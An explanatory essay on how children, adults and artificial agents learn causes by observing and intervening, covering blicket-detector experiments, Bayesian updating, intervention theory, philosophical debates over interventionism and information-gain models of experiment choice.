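# Learning causes by exploring and intervening, in children and in artificial agents

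## Causal learning, exploration and reward: the basic ideas

Causal learning is the process by which a person, an animal or a machine works out which things affect which others. A learner can use both what it observes and what happens when it acts. Suppose a four-year-old watches her older brother play with a box that sometimes lights up. He always puts a red block and a blue block on it together, and each time the box glows. Perhaps only the red block lights the box, perhaps only the blue one, perhaps either would, or perhaps the box needs both. She can't tell which by watching, because he never uses the blocks separately. She would learn more by taking the blue block off and looking at the light than by watching him repeat the same action. Kushnir and Gopnik (2007), in *Conditional probability versus spatial contiguity in causal learning*, showed preschoolers a similar toy, which lit up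 and played music in the presence of certain objects. What does acting on such a toy add to watching it, and what motivates a learner to act?

Researchers write the possibilities down as causal graphs. Each variable (red block on or off, light on or off) is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The pattern of arrows is the system's causal structure. Evidence like the brother's is confounded, meaning that two possible causes always vary together, so an observer can't attribute the effect to either one.

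Everyday confounding is usually less tidy. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give an example in which the students who spend the least time on their problem sets tend to get the highest grades. One graph has an arrow from study time to grades, which would mean that studying less raises grades. Another leaves that arrow out and adds a third variable, aptitude, with one arrow to study time (able students finish sooner) and one to grades. Both graphs fit the records, and more records of the same kind won't show which is right. Lange and Kording point out that the learner needs either outside knowledge or a different kind of data. The most direct way to get different data is to intervene, which means setting a variable from outside the system so that its usual causes no longer affect it.

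### The blicket detector

Much of the research on how children learn causes uses one piece of apparatus. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in *Detecting blickets* (2000) as a machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects are placed on it. These objects are called "blickets", an invented word, and their colour and shape don't reliably identify them. Gopnik and Sobel showed the machine to children aged two to four. Even the youngest sometimes decided whether an object was a blicket by its effect on the machine rather than its appearance. In one task, an object was present when the machine lit up but didn't cause it to, and children rarely called an object a blicket because of that association alone.

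The machine can follow a disjunctive rule, where any one blicket is enough to turn it on, or a conjunctive rule, where blickets have to act together. In the strict form of the conjunctive rule, every blicket must be on the machine; in a looser form, any two are enough. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, compare the disjunctive rule to a burglar alarm, which an intruder or the wind can set off, and the conjunctive rule to a microwave, which must be plugged in and have its button pressed. Both rules have the same causal graph, with an arrow from each blicket to the light, but the causes combine differently. A learner who has drawn all the arrows correctly may therefore still not know how to work the machine.

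The rule also changes what a given result means. Suppose block D fails to light the machine alone, block E fails alone, and D and F together succeed. If the rule is disjunctive, F is a blicket and D and E are not. If it is conjunctive in the looser form, D and F are both blickets and E is anyone's guess, since a blicket would have failed alone too. (The strict form would rule E out, because the machine lit without it.) Lucas and colleagues, who had the looser form in mind, used this ambiguous pattern as their test, after first showing people other objects whose behaviour pointed to one rule or the other. What people could carry over from the first set of objects to the second was an overhypothesis, a belief about what kind of causal rule holds, which then guides learning about particular causes. (Graphs handle this sort of generalisation less gracefully. Lange and Kording observe that people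 readily extend what they know about cups to bowls, and that the standard formalism can express such analogies only awkwardly.)

In later versions, the learner operates the machine. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults four objects on a screen and let them test any combination, as often as they liked. The participants then chose which objects were causal and whether the machine followed an "all" rule or an "any" rule. Four objects make 16 possible sets of blickets, and the two rules double that to 32 hypotheses. A few of these are equivalent, because the two rules make the same predictions when there is only one blicket.

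### Updating beliefs over a few hypotheses

How should a learner move between hypotheses as results come in? The usual answer is Bayes' rule. The learner gives each hypothesis *h* a starting probability, the prior P(*h*), and then weights it by how probable that hypothesis makes the observed data *d*:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*d* | *h*′) P(*h*′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses and makes the new probabilities add up to one. Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues work through an example in *Bayes and blickets* with two objects, A and B, and a disjunctive machine that never misfires. There are four possible graphs. Because the machine is this reliable, updating only requires eliminating the graphs that are inconsistent with the result and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If each object starts with an even chance of being a blicket, the probabilities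 are as follows.

| Which objects are blickets | Before any trial | After A and B together light the machine | After A alone also lights it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B only | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Chance that A is a blicket | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Chance that B is a blicket | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The middle column shows where the girl watching her brother gets stuck, if she assumes that one blicket is enough to light the box. Seeing A and B light the box together again, however many times, rules out nothing further, but a single trial of A alone does. If the box stays dark, B must be the blicket. If it lights, A is certainly a blicket, and the probability that B is one returns to its starting value, because A alone explains why the pair lit the box. A trial of B alone then settles whether B is a blicket too.

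People's judgments about a cause depend on how common they believe such causes are, as well as on the trials they see. Griffiths and colleagues tested this on 60 college students with a disguised coffee maker that supposedly detected "super lead" in pencils. Each student first saw 12 pencils placed on the detector, of which 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 set it off, depending on the group. Two new pencils then set it off together, and afterward one of them set it off alone. The students rated each new pencil's chances of containing super lead at three points. When super lead is rare (2 in 12), Bayes' rule gives the pencil that was not tested alone a probability of about 0.55 after the joint trial and 0.17 at the end. When it is common (10 in 12), the figures are 0.86 and 0.83. The rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the students' 30 average ratings, with no parameters adjusted to improve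 the fit. The correlation was only 0.325 for a rival measure based solely on how often cause and effect occur together, which does not account for how common super lead is.

Four-year-olds show a coarser version of the same pattern. In an earlier experiment that Griffiths and colleagues describe, they nearly always called the object that had worked alone a blicket, but were likely to call its partner one only when blickets were common. Three-year-olds did not adjust for how common blickets were. The adult result rests on group averages, so it is good evidence that people's judgments roughly match what Bayes' rule predicts, but weaker evidence that any one person calculates this way.

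Real mechanisms also misfire, which makes a single trial weaker evidence. Suppose a blicket fails to set off the machine one time in ten, and an ordinary object sets it off one time in ten. If an object is equally likely to be a blicket or not, one failure leaves a 10% chance that it is a blicket, and a second failure lowers the chance to a little over 1%. This is why people are convinced by one flick of a light switch but not by one headache pill that seems to work.

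### Reinforcement learning and the price of exploring

A learner can use Bayes' rule to interpret the result of a test, but the rule doesn't determine which test to run or why to run one at all. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning by trial and error, starts with the choice of action. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward, but no teacher points out the right action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has done and seen, and it learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward over time. Designers usually multiply the value of a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, with γ slightly below one, so that a reward counts for more the sooner it arrives.

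At the blicket detector, the state could be which objects are on the machine and whether it is lit, and the actions would be adding or removing an object. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the light is on. If it happens to try A and B together early on, it can leave them there and collect 1 per step indefinitely, but it will never find out which block was responsible. Removing B would help it find out, but might turn the light off and lose it some reward. *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues, 2017) describes this trade-off between exploring and exploiting as a choice between gathering information about actions and outcomes and taking the actions most likely to maximise reward.

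*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) sharply contrasts reinforcement learning, which aims at reward, with causal learning, which aims at the true structure of the world. In this account, a classical reinforcement learning agent learns about its surroundings only to collect more reward later. This fairly describes the usual set-up, but the designer can narrow the gap. If the agent is rewarded only for correctly naming the blickets at the end, finding the structure becomes the way to get the reward. However, the designer can't write such a reward for every causal fact that might one day be useful.

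The simplest way to make an agent explore is to have it act at random a small fraction of the time. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that such methods are enough in some environments but leave the agent stuck in others, especially where rewards are sparse. For example, if a reward comes only after ten correct moves in a row, with two options at each, an agent choosing at random reaches it about once in a thousand tries.

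A popular remedy is to pay the agent for exploring, and the payment usually takes this form:

total reward = task reward + η × intrinsic reward

The task reward comes from the environment. The agent's program computes the intrinsic reward from the agent's experience or learning, for instance from how new or surprising a state is, how fast the agent's predictions are improving, or how much control the agent has. The weight η sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the task reward, and designers may reduce it during training.

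Suppose the intrinsic reward is 1 the first time the agent tries a combination of blocks and 0 after that. The agent already has a pair that lights the machine, and it gives some untried combination a 30% chance of doing so. Looking one step ahead, using the pair again is worth 1 and trying the new combination is worth 0.3 + η, so the agent stays with the pair if η is 0.5 and experiments if η is 1. Once it has tried every combination, the bonus is gone and it returns to the pair that works. If the bonus never faded, the agent might keep giving up light for novelty. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus can bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the task. The bonus also doesn't depend on whether a trial reveals anything about causes. If two blocks already light a disjunctive machine, adding a third can reveal nothing about the third block, but the agent still receives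 the full bonus.

A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) set up to take actions in an environment and read the results. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) tests one on a simulated blicket detector with five objects. On each turn, the agent places or removes an object and reads whether the machine is active. It has to submit the list of blickets and the type of rule within 75 steps. The agent's written task is to identify the causal structure, whereas the earlier reward was for keeping the light on.

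### Exploring, being intrinsically motivated, and intervening

A girl who lifts the blue block off the box just to see what will happen is exploring, intrinsically motivated and intervening. Exploration describes her behaviour, since she doesn't know the outcome of her action and can learn from it. Intrinsic motivation describes why she acts, and intervention describes what her action does to the causal system. The three often occur together in play, so they are easy to confuse. A review of the psychology, *On what motivates us*, suggests that explore–exploit choices could be an objective measure of intrinsic motivation, since spontaneous novelty-seeking reflects it. But a person in a paid foraging game may try a new option because it could pay better, so the choice alone doesn't show whether the motivation was intrinsic.

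Motive needs the most care of the three. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan start from the standard psychological definition, that people are intrinsically motivated when they do something for its own sake rather than for a separate result. They distinguish intrinsic motives from internal ones. A child who does his homework to escape punishment has an external, extrinsic motive. If he does it because he dreams of a certain job, his motive is internal but still extrinsic. It is intrinsic only if he enjoys the problems. For machines they want a more exact definition, so they borrow the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's idea that intrinsic interest depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it got, regardless of what the information means. By this definition, a robot's drive to seek surprising situations is intrinsic, but its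 drive to recharge its battery is not, even though the signal comes from inside the robot.

Exploration, intervention and intrinsic motivation can each occur without the other two. A woman whose heating has failed in the night goes round the house reading the thermometers and the boiler's pressure gauge. She is exploring, but not because she enjoys it, and she has not yet changed anything in the heating system. A father who puts a known blicket on the machine to quiet a crying baby is intervening without exploring, and his reason is extrinsic. An intervention can also be accidental. Lange and Kording give the example of someone knocking a glass to the floor by accident.

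Intrinsic motivation on its own is the least obvious case. Oudeyer and Kaplan count reading novels and watching films among the things adults do for their own sake, and someone rereading a favourite novel learns little that is new and acts on nothing but the pages. One family of robot designs in their survey computes reward from how the sensor channels relate at that moment, regardless of what the robot has already learned. A robot rewarded for signals that rise and fall together could sit in front of a swinging pendulum indefinitely. Their definition of intrinsic motivation also covers a robot that only chooses where to look, and looks at whatever it predicts worst. That robot is curious and explores, but if its world contained the box and the two blocks that always move together, it could not work out the cause any better than the girl who only watches.

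## What acting on a system reveals that watching it does not

When the girl lifts the blue block off the box, her brother's habit no longer determines where the block is. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized this idea, and James Woodward explains his method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Pearl writes an equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes and a term for everything the model leaves out. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it.

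If B equals A plus some disturbance and C is twice B, the causal graph is A → B → C. Setting B to 7 makes C equal 14 whatever A is, and A keeps the value it would have had anyway. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, uses this example and gives a computer-checked proof that replacing equations with constants always removes exactly the arrows into the variables being set. Makhija also proves that an intervention can't change anything upstream of it, which is why interventions can reveal the direction of an arrow.

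Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat randomisation as the typical intervention. The experimenter sets a variable by something like a coin toss, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) point out in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that randomising a variable therefore hides what usually influences it, even though it shows what the variable influences.

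Pearl's notation distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. P(Y | X = *x*) is the probability of Y when X is observed to be *x*, and P(Y | do(X = *x*)) is its probability when someone sets X to *x*. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that the second is an ordinary conditional probability in a causal graph altered to represent the intervention, rather than in the original graph. For example, a storm is more likely when a barometer reads low, because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the chance of a storm.

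### A lamp and a fan

Suppose someone watches a lamp and a fan through a window for a month. Both are on in 45% of observations, both are off in 45%, and each is on alone in 5%.

Perhaps the lamp drives the fan, which copies it nine times out of ten, or the fan drives the lamp in the same way, or a hidden switch drives both, and each independently copies the switch about 94.7% of the time. (With a hidden switch, the lamp and fan agree when both copy it or both fail to, which happens with probability 0.947² + 0.053², or about 0.9.) All three arrangements produce the same four percentages, so another month of watching through the window would only measure those percentages more precisely. The arrangements differ in what happens when someone goes in and uses the controls.

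| Arrangement | Chance that the fan is running when the lamp happens to be on | Chance that the fan is running when someone switches the lamp on | Chance that the lamp is on when someone switches the fan on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp drives fan | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Fan drives lamp | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden switch drives both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the fan drives the lamp, switching the lamp on by hand overrides the fan's control of it, and the fan still runs half the time. The same happens if a hidden switch drives both. Switching the lamp on therefore tests whether the lamp drives the fan. It can't distinguish the other two arrangements from each other, but switching the fan on can.

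Lighting the lamp once provides only weak evidence. If the three arrangements start out equally likely and the fan runs the first time someone lights the lamp, the probability that the lamp drives the fan rises only from 0.33 to 0.47. If the fan runs all five times the lamp is lit, the probability reaches 0.90. Which control to try first depends on the starting odds, since a person who already doubts that the lamp does anything would learn more by trying the fan.

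The lamp could also affect the fan while a hidden cause affects both. Suppose the fan runs on 70% of the occasions when someone switches the lamp on. That is more than half, so the lamp affects the fan. But it is less than the 90% at the window, so a hidden cause must account for the rest of the association, provided that the fan doesn't also affect the lamp. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) uses this comparison of seeing with doing, called a do-see test, to find hidden causes. It needs this test because tests of independence between variables can't in general reveal a hidden cause behind two variables already joined by an arrow.

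### What watching can still settle

Two causal structures are observationally equivalent when they fit the same observations equally well, however many observations there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows how easily this arises. Let X affect Y, and let X and Y both affect Z:

Y = *a*X + U

Z = *b*X + *c*Y + V

U and V stand for everything the model omits. Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives

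Z = *d*X + W, where *d* = *b* + *ac* and W = *c*U + V

Suppose Y = *a*X + U and Z = *b*X + *c*Y + V, where U and V are unobserved influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = *d*X + W, where *d* = *b* + *ac* and W = *c*U + V. Y no longer appears in the equation for Z, but X, Y and Z keep the same values and correlations. The two versions differ in what they predict when someone changes Y. If *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and *c* is 3, then *d* is 7. Raising Y by one unit while holding X fixed raises Z by 3 under the original equations but leaves Z unchanged under the rewritten ones. The rewritten version fits the data only because W contains U, which also affects Y, so U is a hidden common cause of Y and Z.

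With three or more variables, watching can sometimes reveal the direction of causation. Suppose A affects B and B affects C. A and C are correlated, but the correlation vanishes among cases with the same value of B. The same pattern appears if both arrows are reversed, or if B is a common cause of A and C, so these three graphs are observationally equivalent. A common effect produces a different pattern. Suppose a bell rings whenever at least one of two independently tossed coins lands heads. If the bell has rung and one coin shows tails, the other must show heads, but if the first shows heads, the other is equally likely to show heads or tails. The two causes are therefore dependent once the effect is known. If there are no hidden causes, this pattern is enough to infer, without intervening, that both coins affect the bell.

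More generally, if there are no hidden causes, no feedback loops and no influences that happen to cancel out, watching reveals which pairs of variables have an arrow between them and the direction of some of the arrows. The watcher has to assume more to work out the other directions. Xu and Zhang describe one method that does this, LiNGAM, which assumes that effects are linear and that the random disturbances don't follow a bell curve. If either assumption is false, the directions it infers may be wrong.

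A watcher who already knows the graph can sometimes work out what an action would do without anyone taking it. In the example of the students who study least and score highest, suppose that aptitude is the only thing affecting both study time and grades, and that the school has measured it. Comparing equally able students who studied for different lengths of time then gives the effect of studying. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) describes three rules for turning a do-probability into ordinary probabilities in this way. If repeated use of the rules can't remove the "do", the graph and the observations together aren't enough to answer the question. The method also requires a graph, which a learner facing an unfamiliar machine doesn't have.

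### How many experiments it takes

Eberhardt and colleagues worked out how many experiments a learner needs to find the whole causal graph for *N* variables, assuming no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the sample. In each experiment, the learner randomises some of the variables and watches the rest. The researchers also assume enough data to detect every independence without error, so one "experiment" means a long run of trials.

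Their argument takes one pair of variables at a time. If the learner randomises the lamp and the fan responds, the lamp affects the fan. If the fan doesn't respond, either the fan affects the lamp or neither affects the other. To find out which, the learner can randomise the fan, or leave both alone and see whether they are correlated. Randomising both in the same experiment reveals nothing about the link between them, because two separate coin tosses then determine their values.

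If each experiment randomises one variable, *N* − 1 experiments are enough to work out the causal structure among *N* variables, for *N* of at least three, and no strategy can guarantee success with fewer. If the learner can randomise any number of variables at once, log₂(*N*) + 1 experiments (rounded down) are enough, which is also the minimum that guarantees success. For 16 variables, guaranteeing success takes 15 experiments when randomising one variable at a time and 5 when randomising any number at once.

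Five experiments can be enough for 16 variables, as numbering them from 0 to 15 in four-digit binary shows. The first experiment randomises the eight variables whose first digit is 1, the second randomises the eight whose second digit is 1, and so on for all four digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one of them while the learner watches the other. Variable 15, written 1111, is randomised in all four experiments, so they can't show what affects it. A fifth round, in which the learner only watches, provides that information. If the equipment can randomise only four variables at a time, the formula gives seven experiments.

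The bounds describe the worst case, in which every variable has an arrow to or from every other and watching doesn't reveal the direction of any arrow. A learner who knows something in advance can need far fewer experiments. At the blicket detector, for example, children can assume that the blocks affect the light and not the reverse. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) instead analyses typical cases, in which the experimenter picks single-variable interventions at random. When the graph is also random and dense, the expected share of arrows whose direction remains unknown shrinks towards zero as the number of variables grows. The analysis allows for hidden causes, as long as each intervention has a detectable effect downstream.

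Hidden causes undermine the worst-case bounds, because watching no longer reliably shows which variables are directly linked. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that, for *N* variables, *N* experiments would then be enough if each intervenes on one variable, or 2 log₂(*N*) if each can intervene on many. For 16 variables, that is 16 or 8 experiments.

Feedback makes causes harder to identify. Suppose a lamp, a fan and a thermostat each affect the other two. If someone sets the lamp and the fan responds, the effect might have gone through the thermostat. Mokhtarian, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models*, show that setting every variable in turn, one at a time, can leave it unclear which variables directly affect which. The experimenter can instead set the lamp and the thermostat together and watch the fan, which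 then responds only to its direct causes. If 16 variables all affect one another, the learner needs at least 16 experiments, each of which sets 15 variables and leaves a different one free. Their method never needs more than 24 experiments for 16 variables, in addition to ordinary observation.

Xu and Zhang prove that the worst-case requirements rise further when feedback and hidden causes occur together, even for a learner that only needs to find the arrows between visible variables. Their method finds those arrows and most of the hidden causes, but it misses a hidden cause that acts on two variables that also affect each other.

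### When an action counts as an intervention

All these results take it for granted that the experimenter's action does nothing except set the chosen variables. Real actions are often messier. Woodward, partly in work with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, stated what an action has to be like for it to test whether X causes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives four conditions on an intervention I:

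- I alone determines X, so that the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
- I doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except for any that lie on the path from X to Y.

If a woman switches the lamp on only when she hears the fan, the fan will be running every time she lights the lamp, even if the lamp has no effect on it. Her choice is free and deliberate, but the fan's state prompted it, so her action breaks the third condition. Woodward makes the same point with an experimenter who looks up the air pressure before setting a barometer needle. Tossing a coin to decide when to act solves the problem.

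This condition still allows an experimenter to choose her actions based on what she has seen. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* notes that the standard theory treats interventions as coming from outside the system, whereas in practice the learner's own causal model determines which action to take. This mismatch is usually harmless. A girl may take the blue block off because she suspects the red one, but her suspicion can affect the light only through the blocks. The mismatch causes problems only when whatever prompted the action also affects the outcome by another route.

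Other actions change two things at once. When a doctor gives a patient a drug, being treated may help the patient recover even if the drug is useless, which breaks the second condition. Giving other patients a dummy pill separates the effect of the drug from the effect of being treated. An experiment can still change several variables at once, and the five-experiment design for 16 variables depends on doing so. It sets each variable by a separate coin toss, so no two keep changing together. If one hand movement always changes two variables, their effects are as confounded as those of the brother's two blocks.

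Some useful actions don't cut any arrows in a causal graph. If researchers give randomly chosen people extra money, those people's incomes still depend on their jobs. The philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines call this a soft intervention. It can be informative because the extra money is unrelated to the other causes of income.

Even after an ideal intervention, a learner who sees no change can wrongly conclude that there is no causal link. Makhija gives a case that works like two switches and a bulb. The bulb lights only when the switches are in different positions, and the second switch automatically copies the first. Flipping the first switch never lights the bulb, because its direct effect and its effect through the second switch cancel out. To see the direct effect, the learner has to hold the second switch still and then flip the first. For this reason, Woodward distinguishes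 a total cause, which changes the effect when the other variables are free to respond, from a direct cause, which changes it when the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed.

### Causes nobody can manipulate

The moon's gravity causes the tides, but nobody can move the moon. It may even be physically impossible to move it without also disturbing the sea directly, because any object massive enough to shift the moon might also pull on the water. Woodward argues that scientists can still use physics to work out definitely what the tides would do if the moon's pull were different, and that this is enough for the causal claim to be true. His condition for a "possible" intervention is therefore quite weak, requiring only that scientists have a well-founded way to work out what would follow from it.

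Dropping any such condition and just calculating the tides from a different value for the moon's pull would not show which one causes the other. Woodward attributes this objection to Hitchcock in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*. One could equally well rearrange the equations to calculate the moon's pull from the tides, but that wouldn't make the tides a cause of it. The moon's pull is the cause because an intervention on the moon would change the tides, while an intervention on the tides would not change the moon's pull.

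For some supposed causes, it isn't clear what it would mean to change them. One example is the claim that being a raven causes a bird to be black. Nobody has a coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten while it remains the same animal. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin regard such causal claims as defective or unclear. They would prefer a claim about the genes that produce the pigment, which a biologist could in principle alter. Others find it obvious that being a raven does make a bird black, and count this against Holland and Rubin's view.

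### Is the definition circular?

Under Woodward's interventionism, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. Critics object that this definition is circular, because intervening on X means causing X to change. They also object that it is centred on human beings, since continents drifted and stars formed long before anyone could manipulate anything.

An older version of the theory is more exposed to both objections. In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They argued that this isn't circular, because everyone knows from early childhood what it is like to do one thing and thereby achieve another. But the woman who lights the lamp when she hears the fan is acting freely, and her experience of acting would mislead her. Earthquakes are also a problem for the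 theory. Menzies and Price say that friction between continental plates causes them because the plates resemble models that seismologists can manipulate. Woodward replies that the resemblance helps only if it is causal, which brings back the notion they were trying to explain.

His conditions for an intervention don't mention people. A lightning strike could count as one if it set one variable and left the others alone, and scientists look for natural experiments of this kind. He accepts part of the circularity objection, that his account can't reduce causation to something non-causal, but he denies that this makes the account empty. The four conditions concern what causes the action and what else the action affects, and none of them requires the experimenter to know already whether X causes Y. She can therefore combine causal knowledge she has with a correlation she observes to learn something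 new. The account also implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, whereas theories that require energy or momentum to pass from cause to effect imply that it can't.

Strandin (2020) argues in *Taking Control* that the circle is vicious and that interventionism therefore can't explain what causation is or what causal claims mean. But he keeps part of it as a theory of intervention, because it supports sound rules for learning causes from what happens when someone acts. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects instead that Woodward lets one test override all the others, such as whether cause and effect are in contact. Woodward accepts that his account relies on a single test, but replies that Cartwright offers no uncontroversial case in which another test conflicts with it and gives the better answer.

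Strandin and Woodward agree that a clean intervention is good evidence, so the dispute matters more for the meaning of "cause" than for the lamp and the fan. But a learner who is just starting out still faces a practical version of the circle. To trust her first experiment, an infant would need to know that her action met the conditions, which is itself causal knowledge. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* suggests that she can often manage without this knowledge because, in many circumstances, deliberate actions meet the conditions whether or not the person acting has checked. For example, a baby who shakes a rattle when she feels like it is usually not responding to something that would have made the noise anyway.

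## How to choose an informative experiment

An intervention can meet all four of Woodward's conditions and still teach the learner nothing. If a girl already knows that the red block is enough to light the box, putting the red and blue blocks on together is a clean intervention, but she can predict the result. A test is useful when the hypotheses she still considers possible disagree about what will happen. To measure how useful, researchers start from entropy, the mathematician Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty:

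H = −Σ P(*h*) log₂ P(*h*)

The sum is over the hypotheses the learner is considering, and entropy measures her uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and 32 have 5 bits. If she gives one of two hypotheses a 90% chance, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and it is zero when she is certain.

Before running a test, she can work out how uncertain each possible result would leave her and average these figures, weighting each by how likely the result is. The expected information gain is her present entropy minus that average. For a machine that either turns on or stays off, the formula is:

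expected information gain = H(now) − [P(on) × H(after "on") + P(off) × H(after "off")]

Jiang and Lucas (2024), in *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, use this formula to model how adults test a blicket detector. It becomes simpler if the machine never misfires. Each hypothesis then predicts the result with certainty, so the expected gain depends only on *p*, the probability that the machine turns on:

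expected information gain = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is largest, at 1 bit, when the machine is equally likely to turn on or stay off. The shortcut fails when chance affects the result. In the example of the lamp and the fan, there are 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which of the three possible arrangements is correct if they are equally likely. There are 0.95 bits of uncertainty about whether the fan will run when someone lights the lamp, but most of that is due to chance, so lighting the lamp once has an expected gain of only 0.13 bits.

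### Four objects and 32 hypotheses

Samiei and colleagues' four-object detector, with its "any" and "all" rules, illustrates the calculation. Suppose the detector is reliable and never turns on if no object is active, and the learner considers all 32 combinations of active objects and rule equally likely. She then starts with 5 bits of uncertainty.

If she tests one object, the machine turns on under 9 of the 32 hypotheses. Under the "any" rule, it turns on whenever that object is active, which is true of 8 of the 16 possible sets. Under the "all" rule, it turns on only if that object is the only active one, which is true of 1 set. The same counting gives the figures for larger tests.

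| Objects tested together | Hypotheses that turn the machine on, "any" rule | Hypotheses that turn it on, "all" rule | Total out of 32 | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0.86 bits |
| Two | 12 | 3 | 15 | 1.00 bits |
| Three | 14 | 7 | 21 | 0.93 bits |
| Four | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0.34 bits |

A pair is the best first test because it comes closest to splitting the hypotheses in half. A single object usually leaves the machine off, since one object almost never works alone under the "all" rule. Three objects usually turn it on. Testing all four turns the machine on 15 times in 16, and the learner then gains less than 0.1 bits. If it stays off, she gains 4 bits, because no object can be active.

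The result of the first test also changes which test is best next. If the pair turns the machine on, 12 of the 15 remaining hypotheses involve the "any" rule, and no test has a higher expected gain than testing one member of the pair alone, at 0.97 bits. If the pair doesn't turn the machine on, 13 of the 17 remaining hypotheses involve the "all" rule. She should then test the two new objects together with either of the old ones, which has an expected gain of almost exactly 1 bit, compared with 0.67 bits for testing one new object alone.

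Testing cannot always remove all 5 bits of uncertainty, because the two rules make the same predictions when at most one object is active. There are five such sets of active objects, which account for 10 hypotheses but only five patterns of behaviour, so the 32 hypotheses produce 27 distinguishable patterns. Four on-or-off results can separate at most 16 patterns, so even a perfect strategy sometimes needs at least five tests. Samiei and colleagues found that adults ran more tests under the "all" rule than under the "any" rule. The 34 adults (out of 51) who correctly identified both the objects and the "all" rule averaged 11.2 tests, although there are only 15 combinations to try.

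### What adults choose to test

Most experiments on how adults choose interventions use systems whose parts can switch one another on, so participants have to work out which parts affect which. In *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* (Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2003), people watched a system run by itself, then chose a single intervention on one variable. Information gain predicted these choices fairly well, but so did a narrower "rational test" model, which assumes that a person has one favoured causal graph in mind and picks the test that best distinguishes it from a graph with no causal links. Many participants' final answers reflected only the result of their own intervention, as if they had forgotten or discounted what they saw before it.

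Anna Coenen, Bob Rehder and Todd Gureckis (2015) gave people two candidate graphs and asked which was right. Information gain again helped to predict what people did, but many also followed a positive-testing strategy, switching on the variable with the most effects in the candidate graphs. Suppose the candidates are a chain, A → B → C, and a common cause, B ← A → C, and every link is reliable. A positive tester switches on A, which has two effects in each graph. B and C then both come on whichever graph is right, so she learns nothing. Switching on B would tell her which graph is right, because C would then come on only if it is the chain.

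Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2017), report that Coenen's participants often acted on a suspected cause even when this was uninformative, especially under time pressure. This strategy, called positive testing, is easy because the learner doesn't have to compare what the graphs predict. It can also be efficient when causal links are rare or when the learner already has good reason to favour one hypothesis. Jiang and Lucas found signs of it among the participants whose tests looked most like random choices. They turned the machine on in 64% of their tests, compared with 32% for everyone else and an expected 50% for random testing.

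Real learners usually run more than one test. In *Conservative Forgetful Scholars* (2015), Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink gave 139 adults five problems, each with three circles on a screen and hidden arrows between them. In each test, participants could fix each circle on, fix it off or leave it free, which gives 27 possible interventions. An arrow worked 80% of the time, and a circle with no active cause still came on 10% of the time. Participants had 12 tests per problem and received 20 cents for each pair of circles they classified correctly, out of 15 pairs across the five problems.

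The researchers calculated how many of the 15 pairs an ideal reasoner would get right with different evidence, to separate how well people chose tests from how well they reasoned about the results. The ideal reasoner would get 9.4 right after 12 rounds of watching and 11.6 with randomly chosen interventions. It would get 13.4 with the participants' own tests, close to the 14.6 it would get by always maximising expected information gain. The participants averaged about 10. They lost more points by misreading the results than by choosing poor tests, although some low scorers in the first version of the experiment seem to have misunderstood the task.

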